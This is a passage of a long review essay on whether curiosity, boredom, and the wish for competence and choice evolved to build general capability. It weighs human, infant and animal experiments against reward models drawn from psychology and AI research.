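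Participants who had found the 2-franc goal had good reason to keep looking for a better one. But their searches did not get shorter over the next four rounds, and they kept returning to the random region, where an agent seeking information about the network's layout would have lost interest. Some of those who had found the 4-franc goal also kept exploring there, though they had nothing to gain. Most participants could afterwards draw the individual links that led towards the goal, so ignorance of the route doesn't explain this. Of the models the researchers compared, the best fit was one in which people seek rarely seen pictures, ahead of those in which they seek information or surprise. Modirshanechi and colleagues warn that the model, with about 30 parameters, is better read as a summary of the data than as a theory of the mind. They liken the behaviour to endless scrolling on social media.

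With the monsters, people could see their score but kept seeing the same few pictures, while in the random region they kept seeing new pictures and could hope for a prize. People seem to respond to both progress and novelty, and they may be fairly good at ignoring random noise only when it is dull.

These experiments also don't test general capability. They measure sensitivity to improvement at the task in hand, and knowing what a cartoon monster eats doesn't help with anything else. *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning* (Baldassarre, 2019) describes a better design, already used with robots. The learner first explores freely, with no goal or reward, and then faces tasks it did not know about while exploring. If curiosity builds capability, learners who followed it should do better on those tasks than learners who saw material someone else had chosen.

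The human evidence on that point is limited. Among the monster players, 64% of those whose choices followed progress mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those whose choices followed low scores. The four-year-olds who were more interested in progress also learned better. Both findings are correlations, and quick learners may have more progress to follow. *No Evidence for Curiosity‐Driven Information Selection Advantage in Infants’ Novel Word Learning* (2025) reports a more direct comparison. Some infants chose which objects they would hear named, others received a sequence that another infant had chosen, and others received a random one. The researchers expected the infants who chose to learn the names best, but found no evidence that they did.

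### Knowledge that will be needed later

Learning progress on its own takes no account of whether the knowledge will be useful. Dubey and Griffiths, in *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity*, start from usefulness instead. They imagine an agent that will meet some of the things around it again and will earn a reward each time it responds correctly. The value of its knowledge is then the sum, over all those things, of the chance p of meeting the thing next multiplied by the agent's confidence c that it will know what to do. Confidence grows with the number of past encounters h, quickly at first and then more slowly, according to c = 1 − e^(−γh), where γ is how easy the thing is to learn. The agent should explore whatever would raise the total fastest, so its curiosity about a thing should be

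curiosity = p · γ · e^(−γh)

If past encounters don't help predict what will come up, p is the same for everything. Curiosity is then highest at h = 0 and falls with every encounter, as in Berlyne's account. If familiar things are more likely to come up again, p rises in proportion to h, and curiosity is proportional to γh · e^(−γh). This is zero for something new, peaks when h = 1/γ, and then declines. At the peak the agent's confidence is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, so it is most curious about things it partly knows. Someone who lives in San Francisco has little reason to be curious about the weather in Kakamega, Kenya, unless a new job is about to take them there.

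Dubey and Griffiths tested this with 40 trivia questions. Participants rated their curiosity about each question, and could later reveal any answer by waiting an extra ten seconds. They then took a quiz on ten of the questions, which paid eight cents per correct answer. One group learned that the quiz would favour questions they had felt confident about, and they mostly revealed answers they were moderately sure of. Another group learned that the quiz questions would be chosen at random, and the less sure they were of an answer, the more likely they were to reveal it. A second experiment used three puzzles of different lengths. People practised the middle one most when each was equally likely to appear in a paid final round, but practised the hardest most when it had an 80% chance of appearing.

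This pull towards knowledge adjusts to future use, as the hypothesis requires. But the participants were earning money, and anyone who wanted the eight cents would have chosen in much the same way without feeling curious. Dubey and Griffiths deliberately count all information-seeking as curiosity, whatever the motive. The ratings people gave before they knew how the quiz would work are cleaner evidence. They peaked at middling confidence in both groups, as the model predicts for people who assume the future will resemble the past, but other theories predict the same peak.

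Effort can affect whether people pursue an answer, but it doesn't seem to change how curious they feel about it. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* (Liquin, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 419 people in total. In one, students rated their curiosity about trivia questions knowing that the answer would take either 15 or 60 key presses. The longer task took 11.5 seconds on average and the shorter one 3.4, but mean curiosity was 3.56 and 3.53 on a seven-point scale. In the later experiments, people could skip the task, and the effort required did affect whether they pursued the answer. The results also count against the idea that felt curiosity measures how fast someone will learn, since people were no less curious about answers that took more than three times as long to get.

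### Paying for answers that are no use

People sometimes pay for information they cannot use, which they would not do if curiosity tracked capability closely. In the first experiment of *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, participants could pay to learn the result of a lottery early, when knowing it would change nothing. They did so on 44% of trials and gave up 2.9% of their available winnings. They bought less as the price rose, so they valued the information, though not a great deal. *Real or bogus*, a study of why people fall for phishing emails, reports that 55% of participants would pay to find out which of several lotteries had determined their payment. The more curious participants got fewer answers right on a quiz about online security.

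In *When knowledge hurts*, Bode, Sun and colleagues (2023) showed 40 people a series of coin flips with money at stake and let them choose a painful stimulus in return for learning each result immediately. Some people were willing to take the pain, though knowing the result early could not change it.

Under the learning-progress account, people have no reason to pay to learn how a coin landed. Knowing the result doesn't help them predict the next toss, so their error stays at 0.50. Loewenstein's account explains the payment better, because the result closes a gap in what they know.

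Lotteries are an imperfect test of curiosity, however, because their results can be good news. *Curiosity or savouring?* measured whether people would wait to see outcomes they could not influence, and found that their willingness depended on both how uncertain the outcome was and how good it was likely to be. The evidence from monkeys has a similar complication. In *Intrinsically motivated oculomotor exploration guided by uncertainty reduction and conditioned reinforcement*, monkeys searched a display with their eyes for a cue about a coming reward, even when an earlier cue had already revealed whether it would come. The timing of their licking showed that they did not think finding the cue would earn them the reward. In those cases the second cue added no information, so uncertainty cannot explain their interest in it. The researchers also credit conditioned reinforcement, the attraction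 a signal acquires by being paired with reward.

Trivia avoids this problem because people have no stake in whether Venus is the hottest planet. Celebrity gossip is similar, since a film star's divorce can interest people who know they will never meet either spouse.

### A misfiring proxy or a taste for information?

The hypothesis can explain all this. Information is useful often enough that selection could have favoured a general liking for it, which then persists even where the information is useless, much as the taste for sweetness responds to saccharin. *Metacognition of curiosity* (2023) suggests that a desire for useless information may come from the general usefulness of information, but leaves open whether people inherit the desire or acquire it as they grow up. Only an inherited desire would support the selection claim. The study also found that people underestimate how strongly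 such information will tempt them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they want it because they have judged it useful.

The proxy account could be true even if information is rewarding in itself, a view that Marvin and Shohamy (2016) trace to Loewenstein's theory. That view is a proximate explanation, about how curiosity works, while the proxy account is an ultimate one, about why it evolved. Baldassarre stresses that curiosity's benefit comes only later, when the knowledge is used. Selection could have overcome this delay by making information a primary reward. Someone who pays to see a coin flip would then be both acting on a proxy and enjoying information for its own sake.

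For the same reason, showing that people keep paying for useless information after a hundred coin flips would settle little, since a built-in proxy would persist too. Testing which information people prefer when none of it is useful would tell us more.

Suppose people have just finished a card game that they will never play again, and they may turn over one of two cards. One shows the last hidden draw, and the other shows the rule that governed all the draws. Both would remove the same amount of uncertainty, and neither is good or bad news. If curiosity evolved as a proxy for general capability, people should tend to choose the rule, even though they will never use this one, because rules, unlike single results, usually carry over to new situations. If information is rewarding as such, they should have no preference. Running the experiment with young children and in societies with little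 schooling would help exclude teaching as the source of a preference for the rule.

A third card could carry gossip about another player, with the same amount of uncertainty at stake. In a small group, knowing who had quarrelled with whom would have helped people choose allies. If people almost everywhere preferred the gossip to the rule, that would suggest a narrower motive, shaped by the problem of living among other people.

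## What does boredom signal?

Boredom pushes people away from what they are doing, often before they have anything better in mind, whereas curiosity draws them towards something in particular. Sotala suggested that boredom keeps people from getting stuck, much as a reward for actions not taken recently got the simulated forager out of its empty corridor. If that is right, people should be most bored when they have least to gain from continuing, and their boredom should tend to lead them to something more useful.

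### How the signal could be computed

Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*, turn this idea into a mathematical model. They treat the worth of an activity as a sum:

worth = Q + VOI

Q is the reward a person expects from the activity itself, given what they know now. VOI, the value of information, is how much the things they learn from it will add to their later rewards. A person is bored when the total for the current activity is lower than the total for some alternative. Boredom can therefore grow because the activity has stopped teaching anything, or because the alternatives have become more attractive. The value of information is itself a product:

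VOI = Gain × Need

Gain is how much better the person will choose in a situation after learning something about it. Need is how often they can expect to be in that situation again, with occasions further in the future counting for less.

Agrawal and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two options, which we can picture as slot machines. One always pays 1 point. The other starts at 0, and its payment goes up or down by 1 with equal probability every round, whether or not anyone plays it. Its expected payment stays at 0, so a player who cared only about the next round would never choose it. But after two rounds, it pays 2 with probability 1/4, 0 with probability 1/2 and −2 with probability 1/4. A player who tries it then gives up 1 point on average, but has a one-in-four chance of finding that it pays 1 point more than the first machine. The average gain is 1/4 of a point for each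 later round, so if all rounds count equally, trying the machine is worthwhile when more than four remain. If nobody has played it for ten rounds, the average gain is about 0.85 points per later round, and trying it is worthwhile with only two rounds remaining.

The reliable machine has not changed, but a person who sticks with it now gives up more by doing so. In this account, boredom is the feeling of that growing loss. Like the learning-progress account of curiosity, the model predicts that people will lose interest in tasks that are too easy or hopelessly hard. It also predicts that people will explore more when they have longer to use what they learn.

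Fatigue has a different role in the model. Agrawal and colleagues propose that it signals the value of resting so that the brain can work through what it already knows. When a rat pauses in a maze, cells in its hippocampus that normally fire at particular places fire in sequence, as if the rat were running a route. This is called replay, and it rarely happens while the rat is moving. Resting is worthwhile in the model when

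γ^τ · B > (1 − γ^τ) · V

B is the improvement in future reward that replay would bring, V is the future reward the agent expects if it acts immediately, and τ is how long a step of replay takes compared with a step of action. As before, γ discounts later rewards. Suppose γ is 0.9 and V is 100. If replay were as slow as acting, B would have to exceed 11 to justify pausing to replay. Replay in rats seems to run about 25 times faster than the rat moves, and at that speed B needs to be only about 0.4.

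In the simulations, agents had nothing to replay on their first attempt at a maze. They then replayed a great deal, and stopped once they knew the maze well. They replayed less when the maze was easier, which would explain why hard tasks are more tiring. But Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had directly tested whether fatigue signals the value of replay. They also mention an experiment that is awkward for their account, in which a task designed to be boring made people feel more fatigued than one designed to be demanding.

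### Opportunity costs, attention and meaning

The model builds on a broader theory that Robert Kurzban and colleagues published in 2013. People can do only a few demanding things at once, so each activity has an opportunity cost, the value of whatever they could be doing instead. Kurzban's group proposed that people feel this cost as effort or boredom. *Inattention over time-on-task*, a recent study of media multitasking, explains that the benefit of persisting with a task usually falls over time while the benefit of switching rises. Someone writing a report should therefore grow more tempted to look at their phone.

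In Kurzban's theory, the alternatives can be valuable for any reason. According to *Feeling the force*, daydreaming is one such alternative, and hard tasks feel burdensome partly because they leave so little room for it. If boredom signals only that something more enjoyable is available, it need not be connected to learning. Of the two theories, only the narrower one, in which boredom reflects the value of information, would support the hypothesis about general capability. Even then, the value of the information depends on the person's own goals, whereas power is averaged over many possible goals.

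Other psychologists explain boredom by what is going on in the bored person's mind. *Too hard, too easy, or just right?* (Embrey, Mason and Newell, 2024) describes John Eastwood's view that people get bored when they cannot engage their minds effectively. Erin Westgate and Timothy Wilson say people also get bored when an activity lacks meaning, in the sense that it does not serve their goals. Agrawal and colleagues cite evidence for both causes. People trying to follow a text were more bored when there was distracting noise, and people found the same dull task less boring when their performance earned money for charity.

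These theories mostly describe how boredom works, so they can be true alongside a theory about what boredom is for. But the charity result limits how closely boredom can track capability, because the donation taught people nothing and made them no more able to do anything else. Agrawal and colleagues can account for the result by saying that the donation raised Q, the immediate value of the task. Boredom would then depend partly on whether an activity serves a person's existing goals, and someone with a sufficiently absorbing goal could spend years on something that teaches them very little without being bored.

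### What bored people do

Geana, Wilson and colleagues (2016), in *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration*, tested the connection between boredom and learning. They asked 25 students to predict numbers between 0 and 100 and to rate their boredom as they played. In some games the numbers clustered around an average that the students could learn. In others, every number was equally likely. In a third type, the computer showed each number before the student predicted it. Students were least bored by the learnable games and most bored when they could see the answers. Boredom was also lower in games where their predictions were improving, and this accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the ratings.

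The random games came in between, although they offered no more to learn than the games that showed the answers. Perhaps students took a while to realise that these games were random, or perhaps surprise holds off boredom for a time even when there is nothing to learn from it. The second explanation would fit the people who kept returning to the random pictures in the experiment by Modirshanechi and colleagues.

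In a second experiment, students could leave a game whenever they liked, and they earned more for more accurate predictions. The games that showed the answers paid best, since anyone could score perfectly. Yet students stayed longest in the learnable games, and nobody played any game for the full 100 rounds. This is hard to explain if people leave an activity only for one that pays better. However, the experiment was small, and the paper reports 20 participants while some of its statistics imply 24.

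A third experiment showed that boredom can respond to alternatives that people cannot switch to. Forty students spent twenty minutes on a gambling game, knowing what task would follow. Those who were going to watch an entertaining video found the game more boring than those who were going to count the words in an article on mathematical typography. They could not get to the video any sooner, so being bored did not help them. The more bored students also chose the less familiar option more often when a game was long enough for the information to be useful. But they made more random choices too, which suggests that some of this apparent exploration was carelessness.

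In a more famous experiment, *Just think* (2014), Timothy Wilson and colleagues left 55 students alone for 15 minutes with their thoughts and a button that gave them an electric shock. The students had felt the shock beforehand, and 42 had said they would pay to avoid another. Even so, 25 of the 55 pressed the button, including 71% of the men and 26% of the women. The public learned of this through headlines such as Scientific American's *Guys Prefer Electric Shocks to Boredom*.

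The data don't support that headline very well. Students who shocked themselves did not rate the 15 minutes as significantly more boring or less enjoyable than the others did. Fox, Thompson and colleagues (2014), in *Is thinking really aversive?*, read the written explanations of the 18 people who had said they would pay to avoid the shock and then gave themselves one. Fourteen mentioned curiosity about the shock, and only four mentioned boredom. Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014) replied in *Would you fund this movie?* that they too had expected people to like being alone with their thoughts. They maintained that people did not enjoy it much, even with time to prepare and a choice of topics.

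*Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* (Eder, Maas and colleagues, 2022) reports four further experiments with 254 people in total. In the first, 89% gave themselves at least one shock, and those who were more bored did so more often. In the second, people sampled every strength of shock beforehand, which should have satisfied some of their curiosity, and the figure fell to 80%. The paper reports this fall as statistically significant, but its result matches a test that treats the earlier 89% as exact. A test that allows for chance in both samples gives a z-score of about 1.4, which is inconclusive.

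Their other two experiments give clearer reasons to doubt that people shocked themselves to escape an unpleasant state. When one of the buttons did nothing, and so offered a painless distraction, 88% of people still shocked themselves. Giving people pleasant topics to think about made no significant difference either. In both experiments, people pressed the buttons most in the first few minutes. If growing boredom had been the main reason, they should have pressed them more as time went on.

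### Boredom in caged mink

Animal studies can help test the selection claim, because animals aren't taught that variety is good for them. But it is hard to tell whether an inactive animal is bored or depressed. Meagher and Mason (2012), in *Environmental Enrichment Reduces Signs of Boredom in Caged Mink*, reasoned that a bored animal should show more interest in every kind of stimulus, even unpleasant ones. An apathetic animal should show less interest in everything, and one that can no longer feel pleasure should lose interest specifically in rewards.

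Meagher and Mason tested 29 mink. For about seven months, 16 had lived in plain wire cages, while 13 had also had a larger compartment with running water, shelves and objects to play with. The researchers then presented ten stimuli, including a puff of air, the silhouette of an eagle, a scented candle and a moving toothbrush, which mink love to chase. The mink from plain cages approached the stimuli faster, whether pleasant, neutral or unpleasant, and ate more treats, as would be expected if they were bored.

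Later studies confirmed only part of this. Meagher, Campbell and Mason (2017), in *Boredom-like states in mink and their behavioural correlates*, tested 20 males and again found that those in plain cages spent longer touching the stimuli, but were no quicker to approach them and ate no more treats. Polanco, Meagher and Mason (2021), in *Boredom-like exploratory responses in farmed mink reflect states that are rapidly reduced*, moved half of a new group of 30 males from fairly bare cages to more interesting ones. After a median of six days, those mink spent less time in contact with the stimuli, so their earlier interest was not a fixed trait. In the combined data from all three studies (79 animals), mink in the more interesting cages consistently spent less time looking at and touching the stimuli.

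So something like boredom exists in an animal very different from humans, which makes it less likely that people acquire it entirely from their culture. But selection could have favoured it either because a restless mink learns things about its surroundings that help with many later problems, or because it finds more prey.

### People who are easily bored

People who are easily bored seem to do worse than others, though one might expect them to do unusually well if boredom helps to preserve ability. Meagher and colleagues cite research connecting boredom with depression, anxiety and a higher risk of death, and other work suggesting that bored people use recreational drugs for stimulation.

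*Boredom in Psychiatric Disorders*, a recent review, distinguishes the temporary state of boredom from a lasting tendency to be bored across situations. The tendency could be harmful even if the state is usually useful, just as chronic pain can ruin people's lives even though pain protects them from injury. A monotonous job or a small room may also make someone both bored and unwell, and the mink became less interested in the stimuli when their cages improved.

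Boredom is also useful only if people can act on it. *A Failure to Launch* hypothesizes that people who are prone to boredom may have trouble telling which activities are worthwhile, or may be unwilling to put in the effort. They would then keep feeling an urge to do something else without ever getting started. Another possibility is that some people take in less information from the same surroundings. *A reduced perception of sensory information is linked with elevated boredom* reports this link in people with and without attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. Its example is a page of German poems, which contains far more information than a blank page, but only for someone who can read German.

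This counts against the idea that boredom closely tracks capability, though it doesn't refute the selection claim. A person may be bored because they have nothing left to learn, or because they struggle to engage with things that could teach them a great deal. A drug or an endless feed of videos can also relieve boredom while adding nothing to what a person can do.

### Skills that need repetition

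Unlike curiosity, boredom poses a problem for the hypothesis. A pianist who can already play every scale evenly learns almost nothing by playing them again. In the model by Agrawal and colleagues, the information gained has almost no value, so the pianist should get bored and turn to something else. Kurzban's theory implies the same. *Superior frontal regions reflect the dynamics of task engagement* explains that, in this theory, the expected benefit of full engagement falls as a person gains experience with a task. But a pianist who stops playing scales will gradually get worse at them. Boredom seems to encourage people to acquire abilities while discouraging the repetition that would preserve them.

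The conflict is less severe over longer periods, because boredom may end a practice session without ending the practice for good. Agrawal and colleagues point out that someone who trains for an hour a day for two weeks will usually do better than someone who trains for 14 hours without stopping. A feeling that breaks up practice could therefore improve it. Activities can also become interesting again after a break. For a world in which rewards sometimes move, Agrawal and colleagues use the formula

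VOI = U₀ · (1 − e^(−kN))

N is the time since the agent last tried an option, k is how quickly things change, and U₀ is the most the information can be worth. If k is 0.1 per day, half the value returns after a week and 95% after a month. Our pianist might be bored with scales on Monday and happy to play them again a few weeks later.

However, the formula describes growing uncertainty about the world and has no term for a skill that fades with disuse. The two may happen at different speeds. A first-aider could still find resuscitation drills boring long after their technique had begun to slip. Once they noticed the decline, practising would teach them something again and should become less boring, but boredom would already have discouraged practice while the skill deteriorated. This might be reasonable for skills that people can relearn quickly, though it works poorly for skills they might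 need in an emergency.

People can get round the problem by varying their practice. The pianist can learn new pieces that are full of scales, and a footballer can practise passing in a small game instead of against a wall. Both keep using the old skill while learning something new. Agrawal and colleagues note that video games and school curricula similarly get harder over time to keep people interested. But variety doesn't help much when the skill is to do something exactly the same way every time, as with a pilot's emergency checklist. People then have to practise despite being bored, which takes self-control. *A Primer on the Role of Boredom in Self-Controlled Sports and Exercise* proposes that boredom and the need for self-control both change during a training session and together affect performance.

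Our ancestors probably had less need for a special motive to maintain their skills. People who hunted for meat would have stayed in practice at throwing spears even if they had nothing left to learn about it. Boredom could then have evolved because it led people to acquire new abilities, while hunger and other everyday needs maintained the old ones. A version of the selection claim could therefore still be true, but boredom would play a smaller part in preserving general capability than Sotala's suggestion implies. People who keep up a skill that daily life doesn't require would also need some other reason to do so, such as an approaching exam, a salary or the satisfaction of being good at it.

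## Do people want skill and choice for what these let them do?

In 1959, the psychologist Robert White argued that hunger, thirst and the other bodily drives could not explain why people and animals stay so active when none of those drives is pressing. As Deci and Ryan summarise his theory, people and other mammals also have an innate urge to affect their surroundings, which operates when bodily needs are not urgent. White called this urge effectance motivation. Its immediate aim is the pleasure of being effective, though the resulting skills may later help the animal survive.

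Deci and Ryan based the need for competence in their theory on White's idea. They argue that pleasure in learning helps people adapt to new conditions and also leads them to use the specific abilities they have inherited. A broad wish for mastery also lets members of a group become good at different things, which can benefit the whole group. Autonomy protects people from the fate of the self-stimulating rats, because someone who acts on their own judgement can weigh a single tempting reward against their other needs.

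This supports the selection claim but leaves open what people want now. In the psychologist Albert Bandura's theory, people want to feel capable because being able to do something gets them outcomes they desire. Deci and Ryan think the experience of competence is also satisfying in itself.

Infants provide some of the best evidence for their view. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* describes experiments from the 1970s in which Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from a baby's foot to a mobile, so that kicking made the mobile move. Babies as young as three months kicked to move it. In similar experiments, babies learned to turn their heads on a pressure-sensitive pillow to switch on a pattern of lights. They kept doing this even after they stopped watching the lights, except for a brief glance to check the movement had worked. They smiled and cooed when their own actions reliably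 produced the effect, but not when the same effect happened regardless of what they did. Rovee-Collier concluded that control itself seemed to have become the reward.

A pleasure that appears this early is probably a primary reward, although three months is long enough for a baby to learn that crying brings milk. Either way, the babies wanted to control something that was of no use to them.

### Four kinds of competence

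A baby enjoying a mobile and a surgeon enjoying a difficult operation may not have the same motive. Lintunen, Ady and colleagues, in *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence*, start from an earlier analysis that found four different ideas of competence in the main texts of self-determination theory. They match each to reward formulas from AI research. The four ideas differ in how closely they are connected with general capability:

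| Kind of competence | What satisfies it | Connection with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| Effectance | Seeing that one's action has caused something | Weak: the effect can be useless or unintended |
| Skill use | Finding a chance to use a skill, or noticing that one is using it | Indirect: use may keep the skill from fading |
| Task performance | Doing well at a task one has set out to do | Weak if the task is already easy |
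| Capacity growth | Getting better at a skill, or acquiring new ones | Strong, if the skills have many uses |

For effectance, Lintunen and colleagues suggest a reward that can be written as

reward = size of the change caused / √N

Here N is the number of times the agent has been in the situation that its action leads to. The agent learns to ignore changes it cannot control, such as the weather. A child who got a reward of 1 for knocking over a tower of blocks for the first time would get only 1/√100, or 0.1, for the hundredth. This decline matches White's original idea that the effects had to be new, but recent versions of self-determination theory have dropped that condition.

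For task performance at the right level of difficulty, they point to a robot-arm system called CURIOUS, which keeps a record of its recent successes at several kinds of task. It chooses what to practise according to

p(i) = ε/n + (1 − ε) · |LP(i)| / Σ|LP|

LP(i) is learning progress on task i, n is the number of tasks, and ε is a small number that gives every task some chance of being chosen. The vertical bars mean that a decline counts as much as an improvement. Suppose a learner's success rate is rising by 0.2 at juggling, falling by 0.2 at French and steady at cycling. If ε is 0.1, the learner practises juggling and French 48% of the time each, and cycling about 3%. A motive like this would make our pianist practise scales again once they began to deteriorate, which boredom alone might not do.

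Lintunen and colleagues ask whether psychologists have been using the word "competence" for several different things. They note that learning progress fits three of the meanings they analyse, which gives some support to treating competence as a single need. But it is unclear how causing an effect, performing well and extending one's range of skills could be the same thing. This matters for the hypothesis about general capability because evidence for one kind of competence doesn't automatically support another. Someone who does the same easy style of crossword every morning may enjoy performing well without becoming able to do anything new.

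### Working for free food

If animals enjoy using their abilities, they should sometimes work for things they could get without working. In the 1960s, a researcher named Jensen described rats that worked for food while identical food was freely available nearby. This behaviour is known as contrafreeloading, and *Contrafreeloading Indicating the Behavioural Need to Forage* lists reports of it in mink, giraffes, grizzly bears, Siamese fighting fish and many other species.

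The behaviour is less impressive than the long list suggests, because researchers define it differently. Rothkoff, Feng and Byosiere (2024), in *Domestic pet dogs do not show a preference to contrafreeload*, distinguish a preference for working from a willingness to do some work before the free food has run out. They gave 38 pet dogs ten meals each, with half the food on an open tray and half hidden in a fabric mat that they had to search with their noses. The dogs were willing to search the mat while food remained on the tray, but did not prefer to go there first. In the researchers' table of earlier studies, grizzly bears and chimpanzees count as willing, but nobody had assessed whether they preferred to work. Even among rats, five of the papers in the table found a preference and two did not.

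Cats are the main exception. *Domestic cats prefer freely available food over food that requires effort* (Delgado, Han and Bain, 2021) reports a similar test of 17 pet cats. Only five ever chose to work before eating the free food, and none preferred working. In an earlier experiment, six laboratory cats showed no willingness to work for food when free food was available.

Whether parrots will work for food depends partly on what food they get for it. *Contrafreeloading in kea (Nestor notabilis) in comparison to Grey parrots (Psittacus erithacus)* reports that both species usually opened a container to get food they liked better than the free food. When the two foods were identical, they chose at random, and they usually refused to work for worse food. None of the kea, which are known for being playful, would shell a walnut when they could have one already shelled, but two of five Grey parrots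 preferred to shell their own.

The usual explanation is that working for food provides information about where to find more of it later. *Working for food is related to range use in free-range broiler chickens* cites an experiment in which Mongolian gerbils preferred food that was hard to reach only when it was hidden. When they could see both supplies, they took the easier one, as we would expect if they had been searching for information. Contrafreeloading is also less common when animals are hungry or the work is harder, according to Rothkoff and colleagues. Hunger should have this effect if the work helps an animal find food later, because a starving animal needs to eat now.

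Another explanation is that animals like to control their surroundings. Rothkoff and colleagues mention experiments in which rats preferred pressing a lever for food to receiving it at the same rate without doing anything. A third possibility is that some species have a need to forage, which eating from a bowl doesn't satisfy.

Only the explanation based on control resembles a broad wish for competence. If the animals are collecting information about food, or satisfying an urge to forage, the behaviour has a specific function and is little evidence about general capability. Breeding also seems to affect the behaviour. Domestic White Leghorn chickens, bred for laying eggs, explore less than red jungle fowl, their wild ancestors, and work less for food when free food is available. We might expect this if the tendency was useful in an uncertain environment and became less useful on a farm, but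 it fits both the information explanation and the control explanation.

### Does play build skill?

Play is the most obvious example of practice without an immediate purpose. Young animals chase, wrestle and handle objects, and many biologists have assumed that this prepares them for adult life. If so, animals that play more should become more capable adults.

Meerkats do not seem to want skill and choice for what these let them do. *Play and social relationships in the meerkat (Suricata suricatta)* found that play used up energy and that how much the animals played depended on how much they had eaten. This suggests that play has some benefit, since otherwise selection should have reduced it. But meerkats that had play-fought more were no better at fighting later. Play also did not make playmates less aggressive towards each other, keep animals in their group for longer or lead them to contribute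 more to its shared work. Young meerkats did not play more often with the companions they later left the group with.

Otters are known for juggling small stones. *The drivers and functions of rock juggling in otters* (Allison, Reed and colleagues, 2020) compared Asian small-clawed otters, which pull crabs and shellfish out of hiding places, with closely related smooth-coated otters, which catch fish. The most frequent jugglers were no faster at getting food out of a puzzle. If juggling trained the paws, they should have been faster, at least among the small-clawed otters. The two species juggled equally often, and both juggled more when hungry, so some of the juggling may just be a response to expecting food.

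Robert and Johanna Fagen found a more positive result among brown bears in Alaska, where cubs that played more were more likely to survive. But healthy cubs may both play more and survive better, which is hard to rule out completely. The blog Mainly Mongoose (2011), written by a meerkat researcher, pointed out that such a correlation shows only that play may have caused the benefit. A negative result can be more informative, because it counts against a particular explanation.

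The failures count most against narrow theories, such as the idea that play fighting is training for real fights. A defender of the general capability hypothesis could reply that play prepares animals for unpredictable problems, so it improves many abilities slightly and any one test will probably miss the benefit. That could be true, but it also makes the hypothesis harder to refute. To test it fairly, researchers would need to give animals varied, unfamiliar problems and see whether those that had played more did better overall. The otter experiment was a limited test of this kind, and its result was negative.

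### Choosing what opens up more choices

Adults exploring a game offer a more direct test of whether people seek options. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analysed how 29,493 people played Little Alchemy 2. Players start with earth, water, fire and air, and combine two elements at a time to try to make a new one, such as lava from fire and earth. There are 720 elements, but only about one in 75 possible pairs makes anything. Players are given no targets and aren't paid, and on average they made 158 attempts.

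Some elements are much more useful than others for making new ones. For example, combining life with clay makes a human, which can lead to 83 further elements, while combining life with space makes an alien, which leads only to a UFO. Brändle and colleagues defined an element's empowerment as the number of elements it could lead to, a simpler quantity than the information measure. They compared each combination a player tried with a random one the player could have tried instead. Players tended to choose combinations with higher expected empowerment, and this had a larger effect than a preference for elements they had rarely used (0.38 against 0.22 in the statistical model). They were also more likely to keep playing after making elements that could lead to many others.

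Players who only wanted each attempt to succeed would show some of the same pattern, because a combination that makes nothing cannot open up new options. Brändle and colleagues therefore compared each chosen pair with a random alternative only when both worked or both failed. Empowerment still helped predict the choice. Its effect was only 0.08, though this figure and the earlier one come from slightly different versions of the model.

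They then tested two new versions of the game. In one, 97 paid participants saw ordinary names and pictures. In the other, 98 saw scrambled pictures with names such as "Fold" and "Nank", so they couldn't guess which elements would be useful. The rules for combining elements stayed the same. Only the first group preferred empowering elements. So people recognise an empowering element by what they know about the world, most of which they must have learned. The desire for options could still be innate, just as a craving for sugar can be innate even though people have to learn where to find it.

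The experiment leaves several other explanations open. Brändle and colleagues suggest that players might be trying to learn how the game works, or setting themselves goals such as making a solar cell. More simply, players may want to make many new elements, and an element that leads to 83 others helps them do that. The matched analysis separates a wish for options from a wish for immediate success, but not from a wish to build up a large collection over the next hour. A better test of whether players value options for their own sake would be to offer them an element that opens up many possibilities just before the game ends, because someone who wanted only the collection would have no use for possibilities they never intended to try.

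*Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* has a similar limitation. Adults and children played Crafter, a game in which people gather materials, make tools and survive, for up to 20 minutes without being told its objectives. Those who achieved more scored higher on empowerment but also encountered a wider variety of situations, so the study doesn't single out empowerment as the motive. Making progress in the game also gives players better tools, which could raise their empowerment even if they weren't seeking it.

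Evidence from children counts against the idea that people are born wanting options. *Uncertainty-driven little alchemists* reports that children playing Little Alchemy relied less on empowerment than adults did, and more on trying whatever they were unsure about. The difference shrank with age. A follow-up experiment indicated that children were using a different strategy, not merely misjudging which elements would combine.

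*Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* found something similar with three imaginary machines that copied stars. The first always produced the same size of star, the second produced a size that matched the slot the user chose, and the third produced sizes at random. When asked which machine they would keep for work, to make new things, 75% of the 120 adults and 49% of the 80 children, aged five to ten, chose the second, which offered both control and variety. When asked which they would keep to play with, 59% of the adults still chose it, but the children split almost evenly among the three.

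So children can see that the controllable machine is useful, but they don't especially want it as a toy. If selection had given people a taste for options because options help with unknown future tasks, we would expect that taste to be strong in childhood. Perhaps children benefit more from finding out what exists first and gaining control over it later. The Crafter data fit that idea, since the variety of situations people encountered rose quickly at first and then levelled off, while empowerment continued to rise. It is also possible that adults prefer options because a lifetime of experience has taught them that options are useful.

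### Paying to keep control

People will also give up money to make a decision themselves. Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, asked 50 people to choose between pairs of coloured shapes. The right choice earned £10 in one part of the experiment and avoided a £10 loss in the other. There was no pattern to discover, so participants were right half the time. After 120 rounds of practice, they could hand each new choice to an "artificial advisor", an algorithm whose success rate and fee appeared on the screen.

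An advisor that was right nine times in ten and charged £1 would leave a participant with about £8 on average, compared with £5 from guessing. Participants used an advisor in 29% of rounds, while someone who wanted only the money would have used one in half. They turned an advisor down almost half the time when it was the better option, but used one only about 5% of the time when it was the worse option. On average, they were as likely to refuse an offer worth £8.15 as to accept it, so they were giving up £3.15 to guess for themselves.

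Overconfidence explains part of this, because people thought they were right 57% of the time. Adjusting for it reduces the price of control to £2.50 where people could win money and £3.53 where they could lose it. Participants also estimated quite accurately how good their decisions about delegating had been, so Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues conclude that participants knew they were losing money.

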